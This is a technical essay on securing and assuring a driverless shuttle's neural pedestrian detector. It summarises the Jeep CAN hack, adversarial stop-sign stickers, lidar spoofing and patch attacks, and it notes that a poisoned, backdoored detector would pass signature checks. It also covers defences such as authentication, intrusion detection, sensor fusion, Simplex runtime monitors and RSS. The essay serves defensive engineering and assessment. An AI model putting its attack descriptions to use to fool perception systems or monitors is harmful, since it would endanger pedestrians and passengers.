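A valid signature establishes that the file is the one the key holder signed. To show that the assessor tested the same file, the test report must contain the tested file's hash, and whoever approves the release must compare it with the signed file's hash. The hashes can differ without tampering, because developers often convert a network to less precise numbers so that it runs faster on the vehicle's computer, and this changes the hash. The assessor therefore has to test the converted file.

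The signature must also cover more than the weights. If the confidence threshold for braking sits in an unsigned settings file, an attacker can raise it until the shuttle ignores most pedestrians, without changing the weights. Wallace Ruiz would close this gap by evaluating the weights together with the code that prepares the images and processes the output.

A signature does not show that the tested detector was sound. If someone poisoned the detector before the assessor tested it and the supplier signed it, it will pass every later signature check, and the signature will ensure that each shuttle receives the poisoned weights unaltered.

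Higgins, Jha and colleagues (2025) point out in *Security by Design Issues in Autonomous Vehicles* that an attacker who obtains the private key can sign malicious data and make it appear genuine. Suppliers can keep the key in hardware that produces signatures but never releases the key, and require two people to approve each signature. Requiring two approvals also protects against a dishonest employee, who could otherwise get malicious data signed without stealing the key.

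Higgins and colleagues also discuss comparing a vehicle's code with the manufacturer's central copy, which fails when the vehicle has no connection, for example in a tunnel. Checking a signature works offline because the public key is already on board. The shuttle still needs a connection to learn that the supplier has withdrawn a version or that someone has stolen the private signing key.

### Checks when the shuttle starts

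Secure boot applies the signature check each time the shuttle's computer starts. The first program, which is stored in the chip and cannot be rewritten, checks the signature of the next program before running it. That program then checks the one after it, and so on up to the detector.

Secure boot checks only the files its designers included in the chain. If the detector's program loads its weights later as an ordinary data file, secure boot can succeed with the wrong weights in place. It also checks the software only at start-up, so it won't detect changes an attacker later makes to the weights in working memory. An attacker can also target the check itself, as in the example of the mechanic who skips it with an electromagnetic pulse.

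If the computer can hash 100 megabytes a second, checking the 30-megabyte detector takes 0.3 seconds, but checking an end-to-end driving model with a billion weights of two bytes each takes 20 seconds. That delay is acceptable in the depot but a serious problem if the computer restarts while the shuttle is crossing a junction, so designers need a separate, simpler unit that can bring the shuttle to a safe place in the meantime.

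### Between the detector and the brakes

An attacker who can command the brakes directly does not need to alter the detector. The control units in many vehicles exchange messages over a controller area network (CAN), and basic CAN does not let the receiver verify who sent a message. Manufacturers therefore separate the networks with a gateway, which passes only permitted messages between the units that have outside connections, such as the entertainment screen, and the units that steer and brake.

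The 2015 Jeep compromise showed how a vehicle's security barriers can fail. In *Lessons Learned from Hacking a Car*, security researcher Charlie Miller (2019) describes how he and Chris Valasek broke into the touch-screen unit of his 2014 Jeep Cherokee over the mobile network. They then reprogrammed a gateway chip to send any CAN message they chose, which let them control the steering and brakes at speed. Miller says that from his living room they could have done the same to any of 1.4 million vehicles in the United States, provided it was switched on.

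The gateway was a barrier, but it accepted new code without checking its source. Miller doubts that he and Valasek would have continued if the gateway had verified the code. They would probably have shown only that they could take over the touch screen. This is one attacker's judgement in hindsight, but a second case supports it. Researchers at Keen Security Lab got past a Tesla Model S gateway in the same way, and Tesla then added code signing.

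Fiat Chrysler reported the defect on 23 July 2015, according to the *ODI Resume* (2015) from NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator. The mobile network provider had closed the open port the day before, which removed the long-range risk. Fixing the remaining wireless flaws required new software, which owners could install from a USB drive sent by post or have installed at a dealer. The regulator had received no complaints of crashes or injuries, though the manufacturer had not yet supplied its own figures.

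The software repair took much longer. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) lists 537,305 of 1,416,376 vehicles (38%) as dealt with by October 2015. The share was 68% three months later and 98.6% in July 2017, almost two years after the recall began.

### What hacking contests have found since

Pwn2Own Automotive, an annual contest that began in 2024, pays researchers who use flaws still unknown to the vendors to break into vehicle equipment. The organiser publishes the totals in Childs (2024), *Pwn2Own Automotive 2024*; Childs (2025), *Pwn2Own Automotive 2025*; and Childs (2026), *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026*.

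| Contest | Previously unknown flaws | Prize money |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 49 | $1,323,750 |
| 2025 | 49 | $886,250 |
| 2026 | 76 | $1,047,000 |

The count depends on which products the organiser offers and how many teams enter, so the rise to 76 doesn't show that vehicles became less secure. The totals also include equipment outside the vehicle. On the last day of both the 2025 and 2026 contests, every target was a charger or an entertainment unit. Hackread's *Hackers Crack Tesla Twice, Rake in $1.3 Million at Pwn2Own Automotive* reports that one team broke into a Tesla twice in 2024. One of those attacks was on the entertainment system.

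This evidence shows that skilled teams keep getting into the kind of unit where the Jeep attack began, though it does not demonstrate an attack on a pedestrian detector. The shuttle's designers should therefore assume that someone will take over the passenger screen, and make sure the gateway stops them from getting further. Publishing a flaw also does not guarantee a prompt repair. Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Automotive 2025* (2025) records a contestant who broke into an Alpine entertainment unit with a bug that someone had already used at the previous year's contest.

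### Authenticated messages

Message authentication protects the braking network even if an attacker gets onto it. The sending and receiving units share a secret key k. The sender attaches a tag computed from the key, a counter c and the message m:

tag = MAC(k, c, m)

The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the tags differ or the counter is old. An attacker could defeat the shuttle's image counter by writing new numbers on old images. Authentication would fix this weakness because the attacker would also need the key.

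However, an attacker who has taken over the camera unit can use its key to give forged images valid tags. A valid tag is also no evidence that an image shows the real scene. If someone tapes a photograph of an empty street over the lens, the camera unit will still give the resulting images valid tags.

A classic CAN message carries at most eight bytes of data, so designers may shorten the tag. A random guess has a 1 in 16.8 million chance of matching a 24-bit tag. At 100 guesses a second, an attacker would succeed about once every 47 hours on average, which is too often for a command that can stop a vehicle full of standing passengers. The receiver therefore needs to limit the number of wrong tags it will tolerate.

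### Noticing an attack

Miller and Valasek attacked the Jeep hundreds of times and reprogrammed its control units tens of times, but it never reported a problem to Chrysler or took any significant defensive action. Miller concludes that vehicles must detect attacks as well as resist them. An intrusion detection system watches the network for unusual traffic, such as a braking command sent at the wrong interval or from a unit that does not normally send one.

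False alarms limit what the shuttle can do with the warnings. If its network carries 1,000 messages a second for ten hours a day and the system wrongly flags one in a billion, it will raise a false alarm about every 28 days. With one real attack every 10,000 days, the manufacturer would see about 360 false alarms for each real one, even if the system never missed an attack. The attack rate is invented, but any plausible rate for a single shuttle is likely to be low.

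An emergency stop for every alarm would therefore injure more passengers than it protected. Miller suggests warning the driver and switching off advanced features that are especially vulnerable to manipulation. On a driverless shuttle, the warning would go to a control room, and the shuttle could slow down while someone investigates.

Intrusion detection also can't be expected to catch a poisoned object detector. When the trigger appears, the detector sends a correctly formatted message indicating an empty road, at the usual time and from the usual unit.

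### When a barrier gets in the way of braking

Security engineers usually want a system to reject anything doubtful, but on a braking network that can mean rejecting a genuine command to brake. For example, if the limit on wrong tags makes the brake unit ignore the camera unit after ten bad tags, an attacker who can send ten bad messages can switch off emergency braking. Higgins and colleagues describe a related problem in communication between vehicles, where timing attacks on authentication could get a genuine vehicle treated as hostile and shut out of the network.

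Engineers can resolve much of this by making the response depend on what the vehicle is doing. In the depot, a failed signature check should keep the shuttle from starting, since a parked shuttle endangers nobody. On the road, the brake unit should respond to a run of bad tags as it would to a lost camera feed, by bringing the shuttle to a stop clear of the junction. It could also accept requests for gentle braking without a valid tag, but require one to brake hard or release the brakes. The attacker could still delay the shuttle, but could not throw standing passengers to the floor or keep it moving towards someone.

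An outdated detector still has a valid signature, so an attacker could reinstall a version with a known weakness. A version counter that only goes up prevents this, but it also stops the manufacturer from reinstalling an earlier release if the newest one is dangerous. The supplier can still restore the old weights by signing them again under a new version number, provided it has prepared for this and can do it within hours.

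Authentication usually adds little delay. If checking a tag takes two milliseconds, the shuttle travels 1.7 centimetres further at 30 km/h. But if a unit restarts and needs 300 milliseconds to agree on a counter with the others, the shuttle travels 2.5 metres before it can act on a new detection. Those 2.5 metres have to fit within the 32 metres at which the detector must find a pedestrian.

Security barriers also add equipment that can fail or be attacked. An intrusion detection system that reports to a control room needs an outside connection, which gives attackers another way in. If the keys expire on a fixed date and nobody renews them, every shuttle in the fleet may fail to start on the same day. A supplier that loses its signing key can no longer repair the detector.

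The shuttle's engineers can look for such conflicts in step 3 of the PAS 11281 risk assessment. They should also run their vehicle tests with all the barriers switched on, because a braking test with authentication disabled measures the stopping distance in a configuration that won't carry passengers.

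## Inputs made to mislead, which network security does not stop

A shuttle can run the same weights that the assessor tested, behind an intact gateway, and still fail to brake because of what is in front of its camera. The integrity premise holds in this case, but the input premise may not. Signatures and message tags protect an image only once the camera unit sends it, so they do not stop someone from changing the street, the lens or the light that reaches the sensor.

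### Mud, costumes, stickers and lasers

An attacker can tape over part of a camera lens, which hides part of the scene just as mud would. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes a subtler attack, in which a dotted sticker on the camera misleads the neural network without anyone touching the objects in view.

An unfamiliar scene, such as a wheelchair user in a carnival costume, usually arises by accident too. The picture is accurate, but the tests contained nothing like it. Other road users can also create such scenes deliberately. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) tested two end-to-end driving models, UniAD and VAD, on about 500 real driving segments. Both did notably worse when the vehicles around them cut in or braked suddenly, although nobody had falsified any sensor data.

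An attacker can put stickers on a stop sign to make a car read it as a speed limit sign. The camera still records the sign accurately, and most of the image looks like the stop signs in the test set.

A false signal corrupts the measurement itself. A lidar measures distance by timing the reflections of its own laser pulses. An attacker can use another laser to overwrite those reflections, adding an object to the measured scene or erasing one. The lidar then sends the false distances with a valid authentication tag.

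*Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) mentions that an attacker could also inject digital noise through a vehicle's outside connections, and network security does help against this.

| Input | Accident or attack | What reaches the detector | Would an intact network stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mud on the lens | Accident | An incomplete picture | No |
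| Tape or a sticker on the lens | Attack | An incomplete or distorted picture | No |
| Wheelchair user in a carnival costume | Accident | A true picture of something new | No |
| Stop sign with misleading stickers | Attack | A true picture of an altered sign | No |
| Laser pulses aimed at a lidar | Attack | False distances from a genuine sensor | No |
| Noise added to images inside the network | Attack | A false picture | Yes, if the attacker has no key |

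### Why ordinary scenes set no limit

As the printed pattern example showed, an input that almost never occurs by chance adds almost nothing to the measured failure rate, yet an attacker can produce it at will.

*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) discusses why a network scores so well on its test set when misleading images are so easy to make. The usual explanation is that the regions of wrong answers fill a tiny part of the space of images but run all through it, like thin tubes. A randomly chosen image almost never falls inside one of these regions, but most ordinary images are close to one, and a search can find it.

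A simplified detector shows why searching works so much better than changing pixels at random. Suppose the detector calculates its score for "pedestrian" by multiplying each of a million pixel values by 0.001 or −0.001 and adding the results. If every pixel changes by one brightness step in a random direction, the changes mostly cancel and the score moves by about 1. If an attacker chooses each direction to lower the score, the score falls by 1,000. A person would probably notice neither change. Real networks are not simple sums, but close to a given image they behave enough like one for such searches to succeed.

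On the street, an attacker can't adjust single pixels and has to use a visible pattern, whose effect depends on its design. *Off the Rails* (2026) placed patches in recorded drives from the NAVSIM benchmark and ran four end-to-end planners on them. In one drive, a patch optimised to cause collisions succeeded against all four planners, while a patch with a random texture left their collision rates unchanged.

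Lidar attacks show the same difference. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019), researchers fed recorded laser-spoofing signals in several shapes to the perception software of Apollo, Baidu's driving system, and none produced a false obstacle. But attackers who choose the false points to suit the detector need only a few to make it report an object that isn't there, according to *SoK*, a survey of attacks on vehicle sensors by Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025).

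### Stop signs with stickers in 2017

The best-known early experiment is by Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. They trained a network to classify traffic signs, and it recognised 99.4% of 181 ordinary stop-sign images. Then they used their full knowledge of the network to design black and white stickers for a real stop sign. The design accounted for different distances and angles, so that the stickers would keep misleading the network as a car approached.

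The network classified the altered sign as a speed limit of 80 from 12 of 15 fixed camera positions. The team also filmed the sign from a car moving at up to 20 mph, and the attack succeeded in 87.5% of the sampled frames. The network's error rate of 0.6% on ordinary stop signs had not revealed this vulnerability.

The experiment tested a network that was not connected to a car's controls, on images the team had cropped to the sign by hand. Lu and colleagues ran two standard object detectors on the same pictures and videos, and both found the altered signs about as well as real ones. They argued that hand-cropping keeps the sign at a constant size and position, whereas a detector has to locate the sign and places its box slightly differently each time, which may disrupt the pattern.

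In October 2017, they claimed only that nobody had yet shown a physical object that fools a detector. By December, Eykholt and colleagues had reported an improved version that fooled one of the two types of detector. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful attack of this kind on a commercial in-car system.

### Thirty attempts on production cars

Most of the research after 2017 still used academic models. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the published attacks work on cars on sale to the public. The team, mainly from the University of California, Irvine, borrowed or rented four recent car models from popular brands. They reproduced three attacks that hide a sign, designing each one on two publicly available networks without knowing which networks the cars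 used, and printed the resulting images.

Two of the cars could read stop signs and three could read speed limits, which gave 30 combinations of attack, network, car and sign. The researchers drove past each altered sign three times on the roof of a car park. In 28 combinations, the car displayed the correct sign every time. In the other two, both involving the stop sign and the same car, the attack worked on all three runs. The attacks' overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% against academic models in the original papers.

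One possible reason is that three of the four cars remembered signs. The researchers showed each car a sign for one second and hid it for a minute, and the car still acted on it when it passed the spot. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could recognise it. To create a false sign, it has to work only once. If an attack succeeds with probability x at each of m independent moments, then

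P(sign stays hidden) = xᵐ and P(false sign appears) = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ.

When m = 5, an attack that fools a network in half of all frames (x = 0.5) hides a real sign 3% of the time and creates a false one 97% of the time, so its chance of success depends heavily on its aim.

But memory can't explain the whole result. The only car without memory resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign reader, and the car that failed twice had it. Wang and colleagues call memory one potential factor and do not establish the other causes.

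The 6.67% may also be too low for normal driving, because the cars moved at only 5 mph. Over a 50-metre approach, a car at that speed has about 22 one-second opportunities to recognise the sign, compared with about 4 at 25 mph. If an attack has an 80% chance of success at each opportunity, the formula gives it less than a 1% chance of hiding the sign throughout the approach at 5 mph and a 41% chance at 25 mph. Three runs are also very few, since even an attack that works 63% of the time has a 5% chance of failing in all three.

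### A laser aimed at a moving car

Until recently, researchers had spoofed lidars only in laboratories or on vehicles moving at walking pace. For *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), Sato, Suzuki and colleagues built a roadside device that finds a lidar on an approaching car, tracks it and keeps a laser pointed at it from up to 110 metres away.

On a private road, a car with a lidar on its roof drove towards a pedestrian standing beside the lane. At 60 km/h, the attack hid the pedestrian from the detection software at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away. That is the braking distance at this speed, excluding reaction time. A half-second delay would add another 8 metres, so the car would hit anyone standing 20 metres ahead.

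The lidar in the 60 km/h tests was a commercial product, but no autonomous system was driving the car. To test an autonomous system, Sato and colleagues used a research vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable mock car. When the laser erased the mock car from the lidar data, the vehicle drove into it. They limited this test to 5 km/h to avoid damaging the facilities. In another test, at up to 15 km/h, the vehicle stopped for a wall that did not exist and stayed there until the attack ended.

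The software that missed the mock car groups nearby lidar points into objects by a fixed rule rather than a learned one, and it failed because the points were gone. Replacing the shuttle's neural network with code that a reviewer can read would not protect it against this kind of attack.

### From a wrong output to a dangerous vehicle

A successful attack on a network may have no effect on the vehicle, so it matters what each study measured.

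| Study | Isolated model | Production vehicle | Driving behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | Stop sign misread from 12 of 15 positions | Not tested | Not tested |
| Wang and colleagues | Sign hidden in about 39% of frames, on six models the attacker had not used | Sign missing from the display in 2 of 30 combinations | Not tested, as a person drove |
| Sato and colleagues | Pedestrian hidden at least 96% of the time down to 20 metres | Not tested | Research vehicle hit a mock car at 5 km/h |
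| *Off the Rails* | Patch succeeded against four planners in one recorded drive | Not tested | Collisions calculated from planned trajectories |

None of the four shows a production vehicle driving itself into danger.

A detector error must pass through several more stages before it affects the brakes. Zhang and colleagues traced the ways a false vehicle created by laser could do this. A false vehicle directly in front would cause hard braking, but attackers have trouble placing one within 5 metres of a modern lidar. It is more feasible to create one further away that appears to move towards the lane. The prediction software then projects its path, predicts a collision, and the planner brakes. A test of the detector alone would probably rate this second attack as harmless because the false vehicle is still at a distance.

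Their survey leaves out end-to-end models, in which it is harder to trace how sensor data leads to steering. For those models, researchers need closed-loop tests, in which the vehicle's response changes what its sensors detect next. *AD$^2$* (2026) ran such tests on end-to-end driving agents, using images blurred by sound waves or distorted by electromagnetic interference, and digitally inserted ghost objects. It describes earlier work on attacks in closed-loop driving as very limited.

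An attack's reported success rate can be misleading. In *Off the Rails*, the random texture had a 100% success rate against one planner, although the collision rate had not changed. An assessor should ask for figures on collisions, missed stops and needless stops before accepting a reported attack success rate.

### Adversarial training

The most direct defence is to attack the network during training and teach it the right answers. For each training image x with correct label y, the developers search for the change δ that does the most damage within an allowed size η. They then adjust the weights θ to reduce the error L on the changed image:

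minimise over θ the average of max L(f(x + δ; θ), y), where ‖δ‖ ≤ η.

The search makes training expensive. If it takes ten steps per image, training needs roughly eleven times as much computing.

The defence also depends on which changes to the input the developers allowed for. Training a network against faint noise across the whole image does not prepare it for a bright sticker on a small part of it, and training on camera images does not restore lidar points that a laser has erased. Zhang and colleagues note that many such improvements come with no proven guarantee and that attacks adapted to them remain a serious problem.

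The results for one planner in *Off the Rails* show the risk of judging robustness from a single kind of attack. Across the wider set of drives, patches lowered the planner's driving score by at most 3.3%, but digital attacks did substantial damage. The patches therefore had little effect because of their own limits rather than because the planner was robust in general.

### Consistency over time

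Software can compare successive frames and treat an impossible change, such as a pedestrian vanishing in the middle of the road, as a sign that something is wrong. Many attacks work only intermittently, so they produce such changes.

The production cars' memory for signs is a simple version of this defence, and Wang and colleagues calculated how it would affect attacks whose designers know the network. One published attack hid a stop sign in 87% of frames, but would succeed on only 45% of approaches against a car with memory. Two others succeeded in around 50% of frames, but would succeed on less than 7% of approaches. However, the paper that published the first attack also described one that creates a false stop sign, and this would succeed on 88% of approaches. The car remembers a sign once it has detected it, which makes real signs harder to hide and false ones easier to plant.

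The shuttle can't copy this design, because pedestrians move. If the shuttle remembered each pedestrian until it had passed the spot where it detected them, it would never leave a busy stop. It could treat a place as occupied for a second after a pedestrian disappears, which would cover short gaps in detection but wouldn't help against an attack that works continuously. It could also wait for more frames before braking, which would make false pedestrians harder to create but would lengthen its stopping distance.

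Attackers can also adapt to checks over time. Zhang and colleagues describe a projector attack that shows its image in short bursts to escape detection.

### Cross-checks between sensors

A sticker that misleads a camera does not change a radar echo, so a second kind of sensor can expose the attack. Zhang and colleagues report that, in benchmarks, combining sensors helps when an attacker interferes with only one.

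The designers still have to decide what the shuttle does when its camera and a new radar disagree. If it brakes whenever either sensor reports a person, an attacker must fool both to hide someone but only one to cause a needless stop. If it brakes only when both do, the attacker can hide someone by fooling either one. For a driverless shuttle at 30 km/h, the first rule is probably safer, provided it brakes gently when only one sensor reports a distant person.

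Combining sensors does not guarantee that they fail independently. Zhang and colleagues describe a physical object that misled the camera and the lidar at the same time. In another attack, researchers interfered only with the lidar but chose an area where its data dominated the combined result. Sato and colleagues consider sensor fusion helpful but far from sufficient, and note that every added sensor costs money and may open a new route for attack. Their crash test does not show how much fusion would help, because the vehicle relied on lidar to detect obstacles.

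### Testing against someone who knows the defence

Some recent lidars mark their laser pulses so that they can recognise their own reflections. Manufacturers introduced this pulse fingerprinting to stop lidars from interfering with one another, but it also hinders spoofing. An existing attack that Sato and colleagues tried on two lidars with the feature removed at most about 20% of the points in the target area. From this test alone, a manufacturer could have concluded that fingerprinting blocks 80% of the attack.

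The researchers then redesigned the attack using what they knew of each lidar's scanning pattern. The new attack removed 100% of the points on one lidar and 96% on the other. The defence had not changed, so the earlier result reflected how poorly the old attack was suited to that defence.

The results from the driving test of the new attack need more caution. When the car was more than 50 metres away, the software always detected the pedestrian without the attack and never with it. Between 20 and 30 metres, however, it missed the pedestrian about half the time even without the attack, so a "success rate" of 40% to 50% at that distance shows no effect. Every attack test needs the same runs without the attack for comparison.

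Fixed collections of attacks have a similar weakness to old attacks. *ATLAS* (2026) offers more than 460,000 simulated lidar scans under attack, from 195 drives of about 20 seconds each, and varies when the spoofing begins and how it builds up. The collection is useful for comparing defences under equal conditions, but a developer can tune a defence to it, and its attacks will not change in response.

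For the shuttle, the manufacturer should give a separate test team the detector, a full description of its defences and a fixed amount of time. The team should attack the detector and the defences together, and report its best attack instead of an average over all attempts. The safety case could then state, for example, that two experts with full access worked for six weeks and found no printed pattern that hid a pedestrian on more than one approach in ten. A better team might still find such a pattern, so the safety case should state how much effort went into the search, and the manufacturer should repeat the test whenever the detector or a defence changes.

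Keeping the design secret probably gives some protection, since 28 of the combinations tried on production cars failed. But two succeeded, even though the researchers knew nothing about the car's network.

### Whether such attacks are too laborious to matter

Attackers may have little reason to use these methods when easier ones exist. As Bloomfield and colleagues noted, an attacker can cover a stop sign, and someone who wants a crash can drop a rock on the road. The laser attack requires expensive equipment and a roadside crew, and the researchers assumed a straight, flat road.

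The sceptic is probably right about a single act of sabotage, but a covered sign also affects human drivers, who may report it. Stickers that look like graffiti attract less attention, and people will still stop at the sign. Sato and colleagues suggest that someone might attack the technology itself to damage a driverless service's reputation, and using a rock would be a poor way to do that.

The stronger reply is that some attacks are easy to repeat. Suppose 100 shuttles each meet 50 demands a day and fail on one demand in 10,000. Together they fail about 180 times a year. Attackers using a laser would need about 180 successful attacks a year to double that number, and would risk being caught each time. Now suppose someone finds a poster that makes the detector report a pedestrian who isn't there, and hangs it where every shuttle passes twice a day. It could cause 200 needless stops on the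 first day, and a copy of the file would let others do the same in any city where the detector is in use.

Hiding a pedestrian from the shuttle is usually more serious than causing a needless stop, but it takes more work, because the attacker has to put the pattern on or beside the victim and keep it effective throughout the shuttle's approach. The manufacturer should therefore rate a poster that creates false pedestrians as more likely than a laser attack or a pattern that hides someone, and test for it first.

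## Runtime guards that limit what the component can do

If a printed pattern hides a pedestrian from the shuttle's detector, a runtime guard can still stop the shuttle, provided it detects the person without relying on that detector. The containment premise is that the guard prevents harm when the component's output is unsafe, whether the cause is an attack, a hidden trigger or an ordinary mistake.

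### The Simplex arrangement

Simplex, a well-known design for such guards, has three parts. The complex controller, which may be a neural network, drives most of the time. It performs well but is unverified. The safety controller is simple enough to verify. A switching rule hands control to the safety controller when the complex controller is about to take the vehicle into an unsafe state. Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, compare this arrangement to a driving instructor's car with a second steering wheel and second brakes, where the pupil can drive as long as the instructor is able to intervene.

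Suppose the shuttle's manufacturer adds a forward-facing lidar to build a guard of this kind. The complex controller is the detector and the braking code it feeds, and the safety controller is a single command to brake at 5 m/s². The switching rule triggers that command when the lidar measures an object in the shuttle's path within the stopping distance. At 30 km/h this is 11 metres, plus the 0.8 metres the shuttle travels during the 0.1 seconds a lidar measurement takes. The detector should have triggered gentle braking at about 32 metres, so the guard would normally intervene only after the detector had failed. The guard's hard braking can still injure standing passengers.

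Musau and colleagues describe the real difficulty in designing a switching rule as leaving the complex controller as much freedom as possible without compromising safety. A rule that always kept the safety controller in charge would be safe and easy to write, but it would make the shuttle useless.

### What the monitors watch

A switching rule needs monitors to detect when to switch. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend monitoring both the environment and the vehicle, so that less depends on the learned component. The shuttle could use several kinds of monitor, which need different amounts of access to the detector.

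| Monitor | Example on the shuttle | Access to the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | A fog sensor lowers the speed limit when visibility drops | None |
| Health | An alarm sounds if images are blurred or detections arrive late | Inputs and outputs |
| Unfamiliar input | Software compares each image with the training images | Inputs and training data |
| Internal state | Software looks for unusual activity among the network's neurons | The network's internals |
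| Behaviour | A lidar measures the distance to objects in the shuttle's path | None |

Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024) point out in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* that companies that assemble vehicles from bought-in components often have neither a network's weights nor its training data. Many monitors that read a network's internals are more accurate than those that don't, but they can need more memory and computing power than a vehicle has. A network's confidence score can't replace these monitors, because networks can be wrong with high confidence. The shuttle's manufacturer can therefore build environment, health and behaviour monitors itself, but it needs the supplier's help for the other two kinds.

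Many monitors look for wrong outputs, which are not always dangerous. If a car mistakes a horse-drawn carriage for a truck but keeps a safe distance, the mistake causes no harm. Sharifi and colleagues instead forecast a safety metric, which measures how close the vehicle is to breaking a safety requirement.

One of their case studies is a simulated aircraft that uses a camera and a neural network to taxi along the centreline of a runway. The metric is the aircraft's actual distance from the centreline, compared with a limit of 5 metres. The monitor forecasts a range for this distance from its recent values, the network's recent outputs and conditions such as cloud cover, then uses the pessimistic end of the range. In many simulations, the network mistook an imaginary line more than 5 metres to one side for the centreline and kept following it. The network's outputs might look steady when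 this happens, but an independent measurement of the aircraft's position would reveal the error.

Sharifi and colleagues conclude that such forecasts are effective for safety monitoring. However, their forecaster is a deep neural network trained on simulated runs, so an assessor would have to assess a second black box. A fixed limit on the measured distance warns later but is much easier to verify.

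### SMIRK's check for unfamiliar images

SMIRK, the simulated pedestrian-braking system, checks its input with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each image by about 97%, to 1,024 numbers, and then tries to rebuild it. Developers train the autoencoder on the same images as the detector, so it should rebuild familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. The check rejects an image if the mean squared difference between the original and the rebuilt version exceeds 0.004. Borg and colleagues chose this threshold so that the number of rejected images roughly matched the number of unfamiliar ones in their validation data, but the check may still reject familiar images and accept unfamiliar ones.

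In the verification tests described earlier, the check reduced false detections but also caused extra misses, mostly of the construction worker. When the check rejects a detection, SMIRK ignores it and does not brake, so the check guards against needless braking. It does not help when the detector misses someone, because it examines only images in which the detector has reported a pedestrian.

SMIRK also follows the rule "once an anomaly, always an anomaly", so a single rejected image makes it ignore that object from then on. This works in a simulation with only one object per scenario. On a city street, it could make the shuttle ignore a person in a carnival costume until it hits them. The shuttle should instead slow down when an image is unfamiliar. Even then, the manufacturer could not rely on the check for objects less than 10 metres away, where Borg and colleagues switched it off because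 they found its results highly unreliable.

### A following distance that a guard can calculate

A behaviour monitor needs an exact boundary between safe and unsafe. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) defines such boundaries in a set of formal driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). When one car follows another, the gap is safe if the rear car can avoid a collision whatever the front car does, within assumed limits on how hard each can brake. If the gap is too small for that, the situation is dangerous and the rear car must make a prescribed "proper response", which here means braking.

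The minimum safe distance is

d = v₁ρ + aρ²/2 + (v₁ + aρ)²/(2b₁) − v₂²/(2b₂)

where

- v₁ is the speed of the rear car and v₂ the speed of the front car,
- ρ is the rear car's response time,
- a is the greatest acceleration of the rear car during that response time,
- b₁ is the braking that the rear car can be relied on to achieve,
- b₂ is the hardest braking that the front car might do.

If the formula gives a negative number, the minimum distance is zero. *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) gives the same formula but describes *a* as the front car's acceleration. That must be a mistake, since the formula adds it to the rear car's speed.

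Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 1 second, a is 3 m/s², b₁ is 4 m/s² and b₂ is 8 m/s². In the worst case, the rear car accelerates for the whole second before it responds, so it covers 21.5 metres and reaches 23 m/s. It then needs another 66.1 metres to stop. The front car stops in 25 metres. The rear car must therefore start at least 21.5 + 66.1 − 25 = 62.6 metres behind.

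*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verified RSS models for cars driving in the same direction and towards each other. Such a proof covers every combination of speeds in the model, which no test programme can do, but it holds only if the assumed numbers are correct. If a wet road reduces the rear car's braking to 3 m/s², the minimum distance rises to 85 metres, and a guard that still enforces 63 metres can allow a crash.

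Cautious assumptions also cause problems. At 20 m/s, 63 metres is a gap of more than three seconds, and in heavy traffic other drivers will move into it. The guard would then brake to restore the distance, perhaps repeatedly. If the designers assumed that both cars brake at 8 m/s², the minimum distance would be only 30 metres, but the rear car would have to brake that hard whenever the front car did.

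RSS also aims to guarantee that a vehicle does not cause a collision, but the vehicle could still be involved in one. The containment premise is about preventing harm, whoever is to blame, so an assessor can't treat compliance with RSS as proof of containment, particularly where pedestrians may break the rules.

### A stationary obstacle

A guard can count as evidence in a safety case only if engineers can describe the safe region, the guard detects in time that the vehicle is about to leave it, the fallback is safe, and there are good reasons to trust the guard itself.

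The easiest case for a runtime guard is a slow vehicle approaching a stationary obstacle. The vehicle is safe while it has more room than it needs to stop, and stopping is an acceptable fallback. *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (Aniculaesei, Aslam et al., 2023) describes a guard built for this situation on an electric delivery van. The guard uses the van's speed and steering angle to calculate a zone that covers its braking path, then triggers an emergency stop if the lidar detects an obstacle in that zone. A health monitor also stops the van if a camera image isn't sharp enough.

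On a test track in Braunschweig, the van drove towards a stationary obstacle at about 5 to 20 km/h and stopped at least 1 metre before it. It also completed several laps without a needless stop. The team had adjusted the zone and the lidar settings to get these results, so the tests show that suitable settings exist for that obstacle and those speeds. They don't measure how often the guard would fail with a different obstacle.

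To prevent needless stops, Aniculaesei and colleagues filter out stray lidar points and ground points, but they acknowledge that their method does not always separate the ground from obstacles reliably. If the filter is too weak, the van stops for nothing, and if it is too strong, it may remove a low obstacle such as a child who has fallen over. The same trade-off would apply to the shuttle, which would also need a larger zone because its braking distance at 30 km/h is 2.25 times as long as at 20 km/h.

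Moving pedestrians are harder to protect. If someone steps out from between parked vehicles 5 metres ahead, even a perfect guard can't stop the shuttle in time from 30 km/h. Musau and colleagues call such situations inevitable collision states, in which every possible path ends in a crash. The guard would have to keep the shuttle from entering them. With the same braking and delays as before, the shuttle could stop within 5 metres only at 17 km/h or less, so the guard would need to limit the shuttle to that speed beside parked vehicles.

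### A fast motorway

On a motorway, RSS can describe a safe following distance and a guard can measure it, but the fallback is a problem. Stopping in a traffic lane may be more dangerous than whatever triggered the guard. A driver who approaches the stopped car at 30 m/s (108 km/h), takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 m/s² needs 120 metres to stop, and may not see the car soon enough around a bend or in heavy rain.

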